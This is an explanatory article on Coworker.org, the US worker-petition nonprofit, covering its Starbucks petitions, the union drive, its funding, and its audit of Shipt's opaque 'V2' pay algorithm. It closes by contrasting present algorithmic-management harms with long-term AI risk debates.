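# Coworker.org in the debates on AI, worker power and who governs workplace technology

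## What Coworker.org is and what it does

Coworker.org is a US nonprofit that helps workers, mainly those without a union, run petitions and campaigns for changes at work. Michelle Miller and Jess Kutch launched it in 2013. The organization also studies the software that employers use to hire, schedule, pay and monitor people, and this research has drawn it into debates about artificial intelligence and who should control it at work. Three parts of its work are relevant to those debates: a series of Starbucks petitions that began in 2014 with baristas who wanted to show their tattoos, a 2020 audit of the pay algorithm at the delivery company Shipt, and reports on the smaller sellers of workplace software, which Coworker.org calls "Little Tech."

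Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, pay, rate or discipline workers, with or without machine learning. One example is a ride-hailing app that picks which driver gets a trip and sets the pay for it. Bossware is software or devices that employers use to monitor workers. Bussewitz (2026), in *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*, an Associated Press story, gave the example of a pharmacist whose managers tracked the number and length of her appointments and then told her to spend less time with patients. The tracking was bossware, and if a program had set her appointment times by itself, that would have been algorithmic management too. In practice, one product often does both. Bossware also includes hardware. Lansing (2026), in *Are You Sure You’re Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, listed GPS trackers, cameras, microphones and wearable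 devices, some of which go on collecting data after the shift ends.

### The founders and their reasons

Both founders came from the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), one of the largest unions in the country. In Michigan Public's *Power Of The Petition* (2020), an NPR story, Kutch traced the idea to 2011, when crowds filled the Wisconsin state capitol to oppose Governor Scott Walker's plan to eliminate collective bargaining rights. Kutch was working for SEIU in Washington and ordered pizza for some of the protesters. She was struck by how many people in the crowd had no union and might never encounter one in their working lives, yet were "fired up" about bargaining collectively with a boss. Before starting Coworker.org, she worked at Change.org, a general petition site that Coworker.org plainly resembles.

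Miller grew up in the West Virginia coalfields and spent about a decade in the labor movement, turning union members' stories into films, art and teaching material. According to Ashoka, a network for social entrepreneurs that chose her as a fellow, a meeting in the summer of 2012 helped shape her later work. Warehouse workers who moved goods for companies like Amazon and Walmart told her about skipped breaks, hidden injuries and how much they had changed since they began organizing.

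In *From Coworkers to Comrades*, a 2022 interview for The Forge, a magazine for organizers, Miller told Zafir why Coworker.org does not simply recruit for unions. She said unions stake their future on preserving the institution and bringing more people into it. She called them extremely valuable but wanted more than one way into organizing. For her, the demand could be about wages or something much smaller, and the group could take any form, as long as people acted together and learned to lead. She would still count it as a success if someone started with a workplace petition and went on to run a tenants' union. Kutch put more weight on practice. She told NPR that people get better at organizing by doing it, and that those who have done it once are better prepared if they later want to form a union.

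### How a petition becomes a network

Anyone can start a petition on the site. Staff then write to the petitioner to offer help. If the petitioner replies, they work out together the campaign's goals and the support it needs, which may include technical help or contact with reporters. If the petitioner doesn't reply but the petition seems to resonate with people, staff share it anyway.

The most important step is when Coworker.org's staff send the new petition directly to any existing users at the same employer. Each campaign therefore adds to the list of people at that company whom the next one can reach. Tim Newman, then the organization's director of worker impact, told Zafir that people usually arrive through a petition at their own employer and then join other petitions, and that Coworker.org provides some continuity between efforts where no other institution does.

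Nur, then a campaign specialist at Coworker.org and now its executive director, told NPR that a petition takes a complaint out of private conversation, which can embarrass the employer publicly, and connects people who work different shifts or in different stores. Ashoka likened the site to a giant cafeteria, reasoning that most people in a large company never see more than 5 percent of their coworkers.

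When the coronavirus arrived in March 2020, for example, employees at New Seasons, a grocery chain in Portland, Oregon, petitioned for better wages and got "thank you" pay and store discounts. The benefits ended in June. Tekiah Elzey, who worked there, started a petition to restore the extra pay, and more than 7,000 people signed it. The chief executive refused, saying the company could not sustain the bonuses without state or federal support.

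### What US law protects

Eight in nine American workers had no union when NPR ran its story in 2020. The share is higher in private companies, because government employees unionize at much higher rates. Even without a union, as the Economic Policy Institute explains, most private-sector workers have a right under the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 to join together for "mutual aid and protection." They can use that right to form a union or, for example, to sign a joint letter about scheduling, and an employer who fires a covered worker for signing one breaks the law.

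The protection covers workers' requests but does not oblige the employer to answer them, because a duty to bargain arises only once a majority of the workers have chosen a union, either through an election run by the National Labor Relations Board or by signing cards that the employer agrees to recognize. A petition to Oracle illustrates this limit. After Oracle told a large group of US employees on March 31, 2026 that they were losing their jobs, some of them used Coworker.org to gather support for a *Letter from Current and Former Oracle Employees of Oracle*. The letter asked for at least 16 weeks' severance plus two weeks for every year of service, and invoked Section 7 of the Act, which contains the right to act together. NDTV's *Laid-Off Oracle Employees Tried To Negotiate Severance After Mass Job Cuts* reported that Oracle declined to negotiate. Oracle's own formula was four weeks plus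 one week per year of service.

The Act excludes many workers, including independent contractors, supervisors, farm laborers and domestic workers in private homes. Railway and airline employees come under a separate statute, and most government employees under other federal or state laws. The exclusion of contractors is the largest difficulty for Coworker.org. Uber and Shipt class their drivers and shoppers as contractors, so a driver whom Uber cuts off for organizing cannot count on the Act for a remedy. Software also manages these workers more completely than any others. On its *Our Projects* page, parts of which date from 2020, Coworker.org says that algorithms manage the whole working experience of Uber drivers and Instacart shoppers through an app on the worker's own phone.

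### The main lines of work

Petitions have been the core of Coworker.org's work since 2013. They grew fastest early in the pandemic. NPR reported that more than 316,000 people joined between March and mid-October 2020 and that the site hosted over 250 new campaigns, most of them about COVID-19. *Workers to the Front* (2024), a post for the organization's tenth anniversary, reports that by its own count it had 1.1 million members and more than 2 million signatures on thousands of petitions. Together, these figures suggest that seven months of 2020 brought in the equivalent of more than a quarter of the membership. Some campaigners are not employees in the ordinary sense. One of the largest petitions, with over 87,000 supporters, came from Etsy sellers who objected to changes in the company's policies.

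Coworker.org's free coaching for tech workers grew from 2017, when a few funders became interested in organized tech employees as a way to hold the industry accountable for what it builds. The coaching covers how to plan a campaign and hold a group together. Miller told Zafir that the more intensive work involves a lot of conflict mediation and late-night phone calls. Coworker.org supported Google employees, among others, in campaigns over racial and gender equity and over the company's role in making weapons and surveillance tools.

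The Solidarity Fund came out of that work. In 2019, a group of tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation asked Coworker.org to help them set up a fund to support one another. Fortune (2022) names Liz Fong-Jones, a former Google employee, as its co-creator. According to the Coworker Solidarity Fund's *Worker Funds* page, the fund incorporated in 2020, opened a pilot that December, and paid $130,000 in 50 stipends in 2021. The recipients included software engineers, warehouse workers and people who work through apps. Apple and Netflix workers started an emergency fund through the same organization in 2021, and a Starbucks fund followed in 2022.

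The fund's stipends are usually $2,500 and carry no conditions. Applicants answer four questions in no more than 50 words each, staff check their eligibility, and a committee of workers helps judge the applications. Recipients can spend the money on a first legal bill, travel, or a phone that their employer does not own. A separate phone matters because labor law does little to stop employers from reading communications on company equipment. The fund also tells applicants not to organize from a work email address.

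Coworker.org's research on workplace technology began with a March 2018 post by Kutch and Miller on whether a boss can read private messages on Slack, the office chat service. In 2019 the organization looked at a new scheduling app for Starbucks baristas. The archive of its *Blog* then lists the Shipt findings (October 2020), a database of more than 550 bossware and employment products (November 2021), two submissions to federal bodies on data brokers and on automated surveillance of workers (June 2023), a study of temporary work (February 2024), and *Little Tech Goes Global* (June 2025).

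### Money and legal form

Coworker.org is a project of the New Venture Fund, its fiscal sponsor, and raises most of its money through the fund rather than as a free-standing charity. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives donations on a project's behalf and provides the legal and administrative support it lacks. New Venture Fund's *2025 Incubation Report* (2025) presents this as a way for a new project to accept money immediately under the sponsor's charitable status while it waits for its own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted more than 100 nonprofit projects under New Venture Fund. The fund also accounted for most of the business of Arabella Advisors, a consulting firm that managed several big left-leaning funds, until it led the purchase of the firm's sponsorship business.

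The Coworker.org *About Us* page still named New Venture Fund as sponsor in September 2026. The page is unreliable on dates, since it also describes the Solidarity Fund as yet to launch, but a current grant supports the sponsorship claim. The Ford Foundation is paying New Venture Fund $500,000 for Coworker.org from April 2024 to March 2027, as core support and to expand its technology research.

Earlier figures are less complete. Ashoka gives a budget of $200,000 for 2013 and $1,454,000 for 2019. InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center and critical of Coworker.org, found federal filings in which SEIU reported giving the group $200,000 in 2013. If both numbers are right, the founders' former union may have paid for the entire first year. By 2019 Miller was looking for income other than grants, such as shared costs or data licensing. Critics of this kind of organizing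 emphasize its reliance on foundations.

The Solidarity Fund is legally separate from Coworker.org. It is a 501(c)(4), the tax code's category for social welfare groups, which may lobby more freely than charities but whose donors generally cannot deduct their gifts. Coworker.org is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can. The two have separate boards and raise their own money. They do share people. In July 2026, Coworker.org's *Our Team* page listed Antonio Aguilera, who directs its worker-led projects, as the fund's interim executive director as well.

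### Where things stand in 2026

Coworker.org's founders, Kutch and Miller, both left at the end of March 2023. In the announcement, *Meeting the Moment* (2023), the staff wrote that workers needed more than "a petition platform or a little bit of coaching" and that the organization would now give priority to Black and Brown workers, especially working-class Black women and people of marginalized genders. Raland Hatchett, a business consultant, became interim director in May 2023. Miller joined Harvard's Center for Labor and a Just Economy in January 2024 to lead its work on how new technology affects jobs.

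Nur, whom NPR quoted in 2020 as Laila Nur, became executive director on May 1, 2024, and still held the job in July 2026. They joined the staff in 2019 after organizing domestic workers in North Carolina and working on SEIU's Fight for $15 campaign. *Rising from the Rank-and-File* (2024), which announced the appointment, traces the start of Nur's political life to 2008, when they signed a petition for higher wages while earning $8 an hour in customer service.

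Wilneida Negrón, a political scientist who came from the Ford Foundation, speaks for Coworker.org's research. The Associated Press quoted her in August 2026 as director of research and policy, though sources differ on her exact title.

The petition site is still running. Former Oracle employees were using it in April 2026, and on July 15 the organization's newsletter, *Starbucks baristas win 700th union election as workers take on corporate bosses* (2026), invited readers to start their own petitions. In November 2026 the Coworker Solidarity Fund reported having paid more than $900,000 to over 300 workers, but it had marked all six of its funds "Will Reopen Soon." Under its rules, the tech and Starbucks funds take new applications only when donations will cover at least five stipends.

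## The Starbucks petitions and whether online organizing lasts

### The tattoo petition

Starbucks used to require baristas to cover their tattoos. In August 2014 Kristie Williams, who worked at a store in Atlanta, started a petition on Coworker.org titled "Let us have visible tattoos!!!" The air conditioning in her store had failed on a hot day, and a colleague in long sleeves near the espresso machine looked faint. The petition drew more than 25,000 signatures from over 40 countries, nearly 14,000 of them from Starbucks baristas. That October Starbucks changed its dress code. This account comes from *Before Starbucks Baristas Had Unions, They Had Coworker Petitions*, a 2022 press article that Coworker reposts on its site.

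Williams told Quartz that the petition first found an audience in a Facebook group of 55,000 Starbucks baristas, and that she posted it to other groups once it became popular there. Coworker.org's founders added an Instagram account of the prohibited body art and trained about 15 baristas to talk to reporters. In Portside's *Where There Aren't Unions, Can Online Platforms Organize Workers?*, a repost of a 2015 article, co-founder Michelle Miller said Starbucks really started listening once press stories appeared.

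Starbucks denies that the petition influenced the change. Its spokesperson, Reggie Borges, said in 2022 that the company had based none of its policies on Coworker petitions and that it hears from employees through meetings, surveys and a hotline. Williams recalled the company saying that it had already been considering the change. "But I'm like, 'sure,'" she said. Within about two months, the company had dropped the exact rule she opposed, which supports her doubts. Still, allowing tattoos costs almost nothing, so Starbucks might well have done it anyway. The petition probably hastened the decision, but it's hard to claim more than that.

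### Bigger demands and the pandemic

Williams had first come to the site over scheduling, a more expensive issue for Starbucks. Tim Newman of Coworker.org told Zafir that she signed a petition about it when the press was covering "clopenings," in which the same worker closes a store at night and opens it the next morning. After her own petition succeeded, baristas started others on scheduling, pay and parental leave. By 2015, about 20,000 Starbucks employees, or 7 percent of the company's global workforce, had joined campaigns on the site. By October 2020, more than 50,000 current and former employees had used the site.

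The clearest failure was over staffing. In 2016 Jaime Prater, a California barista, wrote a petition titled "Starbucks, Lack of Labor Is Killing Morale," and more than 10,000 self-identified employees signed it in under six weeks. Howard Schultz, then the chief executive, phoned Prater and referred him to the president of the Americas business. Prater says he got back pay for a promotion he had missed, but the company never addressed the shortage. Borges disputes that there was a shortage. Ten years later, *Starbucks workers rise up in Red Cup Rebellion* (Lamkin, 2026) quoted baristas on a Chicago picket line who were still asking for more staff.

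Baristas also claim several wins, including expanded paid parental leave, needle-disposal boxes in store bathrooms, a six-week closure with pay early in the pandemic and a mask requirement. Starbucks made each change after workers asked for it, but the evidence that their requests led to the changes is weak. For parental leave, the evidence is mostly Newman's word. He pointed out that Schultz later cited the benefit when arguing against a union. For the needle boxes and the paid closure, the evidence is the baristas' own claim. NPR credited the baristas with the mask rule, but many governments and retailers were adopting mask rules in 2020, and some were also closing stores. Borges's denial applies to all of the claimed wins.

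Workers at other employers also started many petitions during the pandemic. The labor scholar Eric Blanc (2024) reported in *Worker-led Unionization Sweeps the US* that worker campaigns on Coworker.org rose by 3,800 percent between February and March 2020. The February total must have been very low. If NPR's figure of just over 250 new campaigns between March and mid-October is for the same kind of campaign, February had six or seven at most.

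Workers had lost some of that spring's gains by the end of the summer. Starbucks paid baristas an extra $3 an hour in "catastrophe pay," plus a food and drink credit, and then withdrew it. At New Seasons, the Portland grocery chain, the extra pay that workers had won by petition ended in June, and Tekiah Elzey's petition to restore it failed. Elzey could only start another petition, whereas a union contract that guaranteed the pay for a fixed term would have let the workers challenge its early withdrawal.

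### Mobilizing and organizing

Critics see Elzey's experience as the predictable result of petitioning. A petition asks for one thing, which the employer can grant, take credit for and withdraw once press attention fades. Signing doesn't require anyone to meet a coworker, choose a representative or find out who in the store would walk out. Even when a petition succeeds, the company has no enforceable obligation to keep its word.

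The usual terms for this criticism come from Jane McAlevey, a union organizer and writer who died in 2024. In *No Shortcuts* (2016), she distinguished mobilizing from organizing. Mobilizing brings out people who already agree. It can fill a rally or a petition quickly, but the same committed people tend to turn up each time. Organizing means winning over people who don't yet agree, inside a fixed group such as the staff of one hospital. Organizers first identify the workers whom others already trust, who are often not the keenest activists, and persuade them to bring their colleagues along. They then test the group with increasingly risky actions and count what share takes part.

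One of McAlevey's standard tests was a petition that a majority of a workplace signs openly, because organizers can see from the missing names where they are weak. An online petition usually has no fixed group of workers to check the signatures against. On the 2015 workforce figures, the 14,000 baristas who signed the petition to allow tattoos were about 5 percent of Starbucks employees, scattered across dozens of countries. An organizer could learn very little from that total about whether any particular store was ready to strike.

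Janice Fine, who studies worker organizations at Rutgers University, said in Quartz that she worried employers might easily dismiss "clicktivism" that never leads to a physical demonstration. She said people who make a pledge in a room with 2,000 others feel accountable for it, but she did not know how that accountability carries over online. Phela Townsend, a researcher at the think tank Next100, added that digital tools don't reach workers without a good internet connection.

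Miller replies that people who only ever see workers lose will stop trying, and that a small win changes what they think is possible. She also sees leadership as a skill that people take into their next campaign. Prater, for example, used the contacts from his failed petition to compile baristas' main concerns and deliver them to headquarters. In 2022, four years after leaving Starbucks, he was still getting emails about the company almost weekly. Coworker.org's leaders also argue that petitions reach workers whom unions do not.

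That last claim is plainly true at Starbucks but weaker elsewhere. A 2022 review of worker organizing by a team that included Thomas Kochan of MIT described Coworker.org as one of many new ways for workers to be heard, according to MIT Sloan. The review shows that the model exists and that researchers take it seriously, but it doesn't measure what the model achieves. MIT Sloan also reported separate research in which Kochan found that very few workers had any experience with or knowledge of the new alternatives to unions.

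### From petitions to a union

The Starbucks union drive went public on August 23, 2021, when baristas in Buffalo, New York, posted a letter to the chief executive announcing an organizing committee. On December 9 one store voted 19 to 8 for the union. Many baristas in other cities asked for help, and Buffalo baristas trained them over Zoom. By the end of 2022 more than 270 stores had voted to join Starbucks Workers United, which belongs to Workers United, an affiliate of SEIU.

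There is limited evidence that seven years of petitions laid the groundwork for the union drive. Miller told Zafir there was "some overlap" between petition signers and union supporters, but gave no numbers. The 2022 article reposted on Coworker.org's own site reports that most of the 150-plus stores that had unionized by then did not use the platform to come together. At least one petition grew out of the union. Casey Moore, a Buffalo barista who was active in both, helped to unionize her store and months later launched her first Coworker petition, which asked Schultz to accept a set of fair election principles.

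For *Networked Unionism*, Canella interviewed 23 Starbucks organizers in 17 states between March and December 2022 and attended strikes and planning meetings. Most organizers said they started with people they already knew. A barista in Richmond, Virginia, said her group built one-on-one relationships with everyone in the store before it went on social media. Online channels then helped the campaign spread and let workers in different cities exchange information. The interviewees were committed organizers, many of whom Canella found through the union or its social media, so their accounts can't show how ordinary baristas came to vote yes. Canella also found that loose networks often lack the resources for a long fight, a weakness that critics of petitions would recognize. Filings for union elections at Starbucks fell from about 70 in March 2022 to fewer than 10 in August.

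Blanc's *Worker-to-Worker Organizing Goes Viral* covers more employers, drawing on 500 survey responses and more than 200 interviews with workers who had organized their own workplaces. The overwhelming majority of the worker-led drives he examined had active, representative committees, the sort of structure McAlevey wanted. Digital tools made it easier to talk across long distances, raise money and have experienced workers coach new ones. Blanc calls this "an entirely different approach" from purely online mobilizing. Young organizers ranked Bernie Sanders and Black Lives Matter as their top political influences.

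His findings support digital-first organizing, meaning workplace organizing that begins online, when it leads people to build a committee. They give much less support to petitions that only collect signatures. None of these studies tracks whether petition signers later joined the union, so a link between the petitions and the union remains unproven. A rough test looks feasible where signers gave a store or a city. Someone could match Coworker.org's lists from before 2021 with the labor board's election filings and see whether places with more signers unionized sooner.

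### What employers can do with the same tools

Online organizing also leaves records that managers can read. *Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper for CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, examined how employers use digital technology against union drives. The researchers collected 142 documents on three campaigns: 58 on Amazon, 54 on Starbucks and 30 on graduate workers at Boston University. The documents included news reports, academic studies, organizers' accounts, labor board files and leaked company documents. They then coded each instance of technology used against organizing and kept the four tactics that recurred in all three campaigns.

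Surveillance is the most familiar of the four employer tactics the researchers describe. Labor board documents described Starbucks's media relations staff tracking likes, shares and comments on union posts, and a press report described retaliation against workers who had signed public petitions. "Spacing" means keeping workers apart, as when Starbucks moved Seattle baristas among three stores after one of the stores filed for a union election. "Screaming" means flooding workers with company messages. Amazon sent anti-union notices, sometimes in the middle of the night, through the phone app its warehouse staff need for work. "Scabbing" covers technology that helps replace union labor. Amazon could reroute orders away from striking warehouses, and Boston University could give a striking instructor's online course materials to a substitute.

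Baristas spread over thousands of small stores need social media to find each other, but their managers can watch them there. One organizer told Canella that her store manager had started viewing the union's Instagram stories, and that she and her coworkers then kept strategy off the account. Managers can also see petitions, because their force depends on being public.

The study can't show how common these tactics are or how many votes they change. Reiber and colleagues chose campaigns where reporters had already found technology playing a large part, and searched for phrases such as "union busting." They deliberately left out employers' statements, including Starbucks's denial that it closed stores because of the union. The labor board found that it had closed 23 stores for that reason. The lead author had organized at Boston University and discloses this in the paper. The study is best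 read as a catalogue of methods, and its evidence for them is good because much of it comes from legal files and leaks.

### Five years without a contract

By 2026 Starbucks Workers United counted more than 12,000 members and election wins at nearly 700 of the roughly 10,000 stores the company runs. More baristas signed the tattoo petition in two months than have joined the union in five years. But union members have taken action that demands much more of them than signing a petition, and Starbucks is legally required to bargain with them.

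The unionized baristas still have no contract. Talks stopped in December 2024, according to OPB's *Seattle Starbucks workers withhold labor, says company won't bargain in good faith* (2025). The union said Starbucks had failed to make a serious economic offer, and it filed a complaint of bad-faith bargaining. Starbucks says the two sides had reached more than 30 tentative agreements before the union walked away. On November 13, 2025, baristas began an open-ended strike. Lamkin put the number of strikers at about 4,500 in more than 130 cities, while Labor Notes' *Baristas Ask Organizations to Boycott until Starbucks Signs a Contract* reported 3,000 in 100 cities. Starbucks said the strike disrupted fewer than 1 percent of its coffeehouses. Some strikers stayed out into January, and the strike ended without a deal.

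The union made a new offer in February 2026. By March both sides were trying to restart talks, and Starbucks proposed meeting in person on March 30, according to Bloomberg Government's *Starbucks, Union Working to Revive Long-Stalled Contract Talks* (2026). Baristas told Labor Notes that the company then resumed stonewalling. In late August the union asked organizations as well as customers to boycott Starbucks, and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, joined the boycott. Baristas walked out again on November 17. The union was still promoting the boycott in a December 3 email, which Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement reposted as *Starbucks Workers United* (2026).

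Some of the criticism of petitions therefore applies to the union too. Blanc credits the union with concessions that no contract protects, including a $15 starting wage and tipping by credit card. But Reiber and colleagues write that Starbucks introduced card tips only at non-union stores, to discourage workers from joining. Both accounts can be right, if union pressure produced the benefit and the company then used it against the union. Workers have also won on single issues. Arria (2026), in *Boycott of Starbucks Is Still On as Workers Press for $17 Wage*, reported that baristas had just won a dispute over a silica-based powder but were no closer to a contract.

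Workers can win a first contract at a very large company that is hostile to unions. In November 2026, Amazon warehouse workers won the company's first collective bargaining agreement in North America, according to Common Dreams' *'Historic Breakthrough' for Amazon Warehouse Workers Celebrated on Black Friday* (2026). Blanc had predicted in 2024 that this would take many years.

### Who pays for the organizing

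Fights this long cost money, and Coworker.org depends on foundation grants. Union members pay dues and elect officers, so they can vote out leaders who ignore them. People who sign a Coworker.org petition have no dues to withhold, and critics conclude that the organization must answer to its donors first.

The objection has some force, because Coworker.org's coaching for tech workers grew after a few funders became interested in organized tech employees. Donors' interests therefore seem to affect which workers get intensive help, but they seem to matter less to the petitions. Williams chose to petition about tattoos and Prater about staffing, and nothing in the record of either campaign suggests that a donor influenced the choice. Still, an employer could wait until a grant ran out, and baristas could do nothing to renew it.

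Dues don't fully solve the problem for new unions either. US unions usually don't collect dues from newly organized workers until they have a contract, so the Starbucks drive has relied on money from outside its stores. Blanc thinks worker-led drives will need far more money from the big national unions. Those unions answer to their members, most of whom work outside the workplaces being organized.

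## Shipt's pay algorithm as an everyday harm, compared with long-term AI risk

### The old rule and V2

Shipt is a grocery delivery company that Target bought in 2017. Its workers, called shoppers, accept an order in an app, pick the goods off the shelves and drive them to the customer. Until 2020 they could calculate their own pay, which was $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the price of the groceries. A $50 order paid $8.75 before any tip.

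In early 2020 Shipt began paying some shoppers under a new rule, which workers called V2, and it finished the switch on September 30. The company said V2 paid for effort. It named some of the factors, such as driving distance and time in the store, but did not disclose the formula. Vice, in *Target's delivery app workers to be paid by a blackbox algorithm nationwide*, reported that workers in cities already using V2, such as Birmingham, Alabama, said their hourly earnings had fallen by 15 to 50 percent. Such claims were hard to check because a shopper sees only her own orders, and a bad month might just mean that customers bought less.

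### How the audit worked

Shoppers first tried to test V2 by hand. They sent organizers dozens of screenshots of their pay histories, and the organizers typed each order into a spreadsheet. Coworker.org then found a doctoral student at MIT who could automate the work. *Bargaining with the Black-Box* (Calacci and Pentland, 2022) describes the resulting tool, the Shipt Calculator.

Shoppers texted screenshots to a phone number. Text-recognition software read the price of the groceries, the pay, the tip and the date from each image. The program then calculated what the old rule would have paid for that order. It labeled the order as old-rule if that amount matched the actual pay, and as V2 if it didn't. Anyone who had sent in at least ten orders could text back "PAY" to learn how much V2 had raised or lowered their pay. Organizers preferred texting over a website because many shoppers had no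 computer. The organizers also helped choose the research questions and edited the bot's messages.

One order in the paper, from September 28, 2020, came to $187.55. The old rule would have paid $19.07, a $5 base plus a $14.07 commission. V2 paid $14.00, a cut of $5.07, or more than a quarter. For any order under $120, $14.00 would have been more than the old rule paid.

The design's best feature is that it compares both rules on the same order. V2 orders in the data paid $13.58 on average and old-rule orders paid $12.36, but that gap may exist because customers bought more on the V2 orders. Recalculating the pay for each V2 order under the old rule removes that problem.

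### A higher average and many losers

By October 2020 the tool had received 5,684 orders from 201 workers. Calacci and Pentland excluded orders with inconsistent figures, very large orders, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders, which left 5,271 orders from 140 workers. On average, V2 paid these workers $0.57 more per order than the old rule would have. But about 41 percent of them earned less under V2 (the paper gives both 41 and 42 percent), and half of that group earned at least 10 percent less.

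Both results can be true because large gains for some workers can outweigh smaller losses for others. Suppose that, out of ten shoppers, four lose $1 an order, three see no change and three gain $3. The average rises by 50 cents even though four shoppers are paid less. The real split looked roughly like this, since almost a third of shoppers gained, according to the paper.

The paper also calls the 57 cents an 8 percent raise. That would mean the old rule paid about $7 an order, far below any average in the paper's own table, so the dollar figure is safer to use.

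Coworker.org had published earlier results on October 15, 2020, in *Data Shows Shipt's "Black-Box" Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*. That release described a database of 213 workers and 6,503 data points, and reported that 41 percent were earning less, by an average of 11 percent. *Bargaining with the algorithm*, Calacci's write-up from the same month, gives the same percentages for only 94 workers and 3,475 submissions, so the release's percentages may come from the smaller group. The 41 percent in the release and the 41 percent in the paper don't independently confirm each other, because both come from the same texting project.

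The release added that things might be getting worse, with more than 60 percent of shoppers losing out in the latest week. That figure came from one week of data from volunteers, and the later paper doesn't repeat the claim.

Workers who lost pay under V2 tended to lose it every week. In its release, Coworker.org took this as a sign that V2 was not just making random errors in estimating effort, which seems right. But the pattern doesn't show that V2 was singling people out, because a shopper whose usual customers buy expensive groceries and live near the store would lose steadily under any rule that bases pay on time instead of the order's price, even an accurate one. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because they had no record of distance or shopping time.

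### How far to trust the numbers

Organizers recruited the participants through social media and worker forums and presented the tool as part of a campaign. Shoppers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to take part. The 41 percent therefore describes only the 140 volunteers and can't be generalized to the rest of Shipt's workforce, which numbered about 200,000 according to the paper.

Misread screenshots are a smaller worry. The software sometimes dropped a digit, turning a $16 order into a $6 one. The tool treated any order that didn't fit the old rule as V2, so a misread order could be wrongly counted as V2 and show a false gain or loss. The researchers removed orders where pay and tip didn't match the total payout, but that check would miss an error in the price of the groceries.

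The hourly figures are much rougher. Calacci and Pentland counted a shift as the time from a worker's first delivery of the day to the last, and estimated that 35 percent of shifts paid less than the state minimum wage before tips. In Ohio, where the minimum was $8.70, median pay under V2 was $7.57 an hour. This method understates hourly pay by counting breaks and work for other apps, and overstates it by leaving out the shopping before the first delivery and the cost of gas and car repairs. Pay below the minimum also doesn't show that Shipt broke the law, because the company classifies shoppers as contractors, who have no general right to a minimum wage.

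By the time the paper came out in 2022, no worker group had used the Calculator without researchers. Workers still needed someone with programming skills to run it and analyze the results, so the project fell short of its goal of enabling them to do their own investigations.

### Shipt's reply and what changed afterwards

Shipt's chief communications officer, Molly Snyder, responded in Gizmodo's *Shipt's 'Effort-Based' Model Is Cutting Pay for 40% of Workers, Study Shows*. She said the new model better reflected the effort in each order, including drive times and the number of products, and that shoppers saw a pay range before deciding whether to accept. Shipt also said that average base pay had stayed consistent, which the audit doesn't contradict. Drew Ambrogi of Coworker.org replied that a change that cuts pay for 40 percent of people is not a raise. Shipt could have answered most of the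 remaining questions by publishing the formula.

Shoppers called a three-day work stoppage for that October and demanded the old rule back, but they didn't get it. Shipt (2022) promised in an email to shoppers that no offer would pay less than $16 an hour, and it replaced the pay range with a single figure. No evidence connects either change to the audit.

Shipt's *Shopper Pay*, a help page last updated in July 2025, still describes pay based on effort and a national minimum of $16 an hour, although some markets have a higher one. The minimum applies to the time Shipt estimates a job will take. If Shipt estimates 60 minutes and the job takes 90, a shopper on the national minimum gets $16, or $10.67 an hour.

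Minnesota got more from Shipt after suing in 2022, alleging that the company misclassified shoppers as contractors. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison reaches settlement with Shipt over allegations of misclassification* (2025) lists the terms. Shipt must pay the state $800,000, give written reasons when it deactivates a shopper, and answer appeals within three business days. It must also keep accurate earnings records for three years and provide weekly pay records on request. In 2020, shoppers had to assemble that kind of record from screenshots. None of the listed terms changes how Shipt calculates pay or makes shoppers employees.

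### Later audits of Uber

The method stayed in use after the campaign ended. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Uber in the UK, names the Shipt tool as a direct inspiration. The researchers had much better data than the Shipt campaign did, because people in the UK can demand a copy of the data a company holds on them, and a nonprofit called Worker Info Exchange makes these requests for drivers. They analyzed 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers, from before and after Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023, which sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip.

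The data covered a full year both before and after the change for 114 drivers. Their average pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07 an hour, counting time spent waiting for a job, and 93 of the 114 were worse off. Uber had said its share of fares was stable at 25 percent. Its mean share was still 25 percent, but the median had risen to 29 percent, and on some trips Uber kept more than half the fare. As with Shipt, the company's average was accurate, but many workers were earning less. Binns and colleagues can't establish that dynamic pricing caused the fall in pay, because passenger demand and the number of drivers were also changing.

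A second tool has a clearer link to new law. In *FairFare*, Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2025) worked with a Colorado drivers' union to collect records of 76,625 Uber rides from 45 drivers. Uber kept 30 percent of the fare on average. Drivers who answered a survey had guessed 55 percent, but the true figure for them was 33, so the data corrected workers' beliefs as well as supplying information the company left out. In 2024, Colorado passed a law that requires ride-hailing companies to show drivers what the passenger paid and what the driver received. Two union organizers said in interviews that the data helped them shape the bill, but the evidence for this is limited to those interviews, and both organizers wanted to keep working with the researchers. The law sets no minimum pay and no cap on the company's share.

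### Whether V2 is an AI harm

Nobody outside Shipt knows whether V2 used machine learning. The 2025 help page mentions "predictions" of how long a job will take, based on factors such as the day of the week, but a spreadsheet could make such predictions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that algorithmic management is older than generative AI. It also cites an experiment in which online workers responded much the same to AI and human managers on measures including motivation and sense of fairness. Shoppers would have had the same complaint if a person had set their pay by a secret formula.

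The harm from V2 is more accurately called "harm from algorithmic management" than "AI harm". The distinction makes no difference to the shoppers, but it matters to anyone using the case in an argument about AI. As far as anyone can tell, V2 did what Shipt wanted. Research on making AI systems follow their developers' intentions would not have helped the shoppers, because the intentions were the problem. The case is still relevant to AI policy because a company could put a machine-learning model behind the same offer card without shoppers being able to notice.

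### The case for putting present harms first

Long-term AI safety work aims to prevent catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, including the loss of human control. Coworker.org appears to have published no position on it, so any contrast between the two comes from comparing documents rather than from a dispute.

Other groups do argue about priorities. *Last Place in the AI-First Economy*, a 2026 primer by Mateescu, Nguyen and Pinto from the research institute Data & Society, argues that labor issues are central to AI policy and that governments shouldn't treat them as a side effect to deal with later. It draws on interviews with 21 experts, including labor and civil society leaders. The primer is a good guide to that side's views, but it doesn't try to measure harm. Its doubts about how much AI tools help experienced programmers are already out of date, but its main argument,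 about who holds power at work, doesn't depend on them.

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns for accountable AI, takes a milder position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to a debate that swings between AI as savior and AI as existential threat because they think it leads to worse governance.

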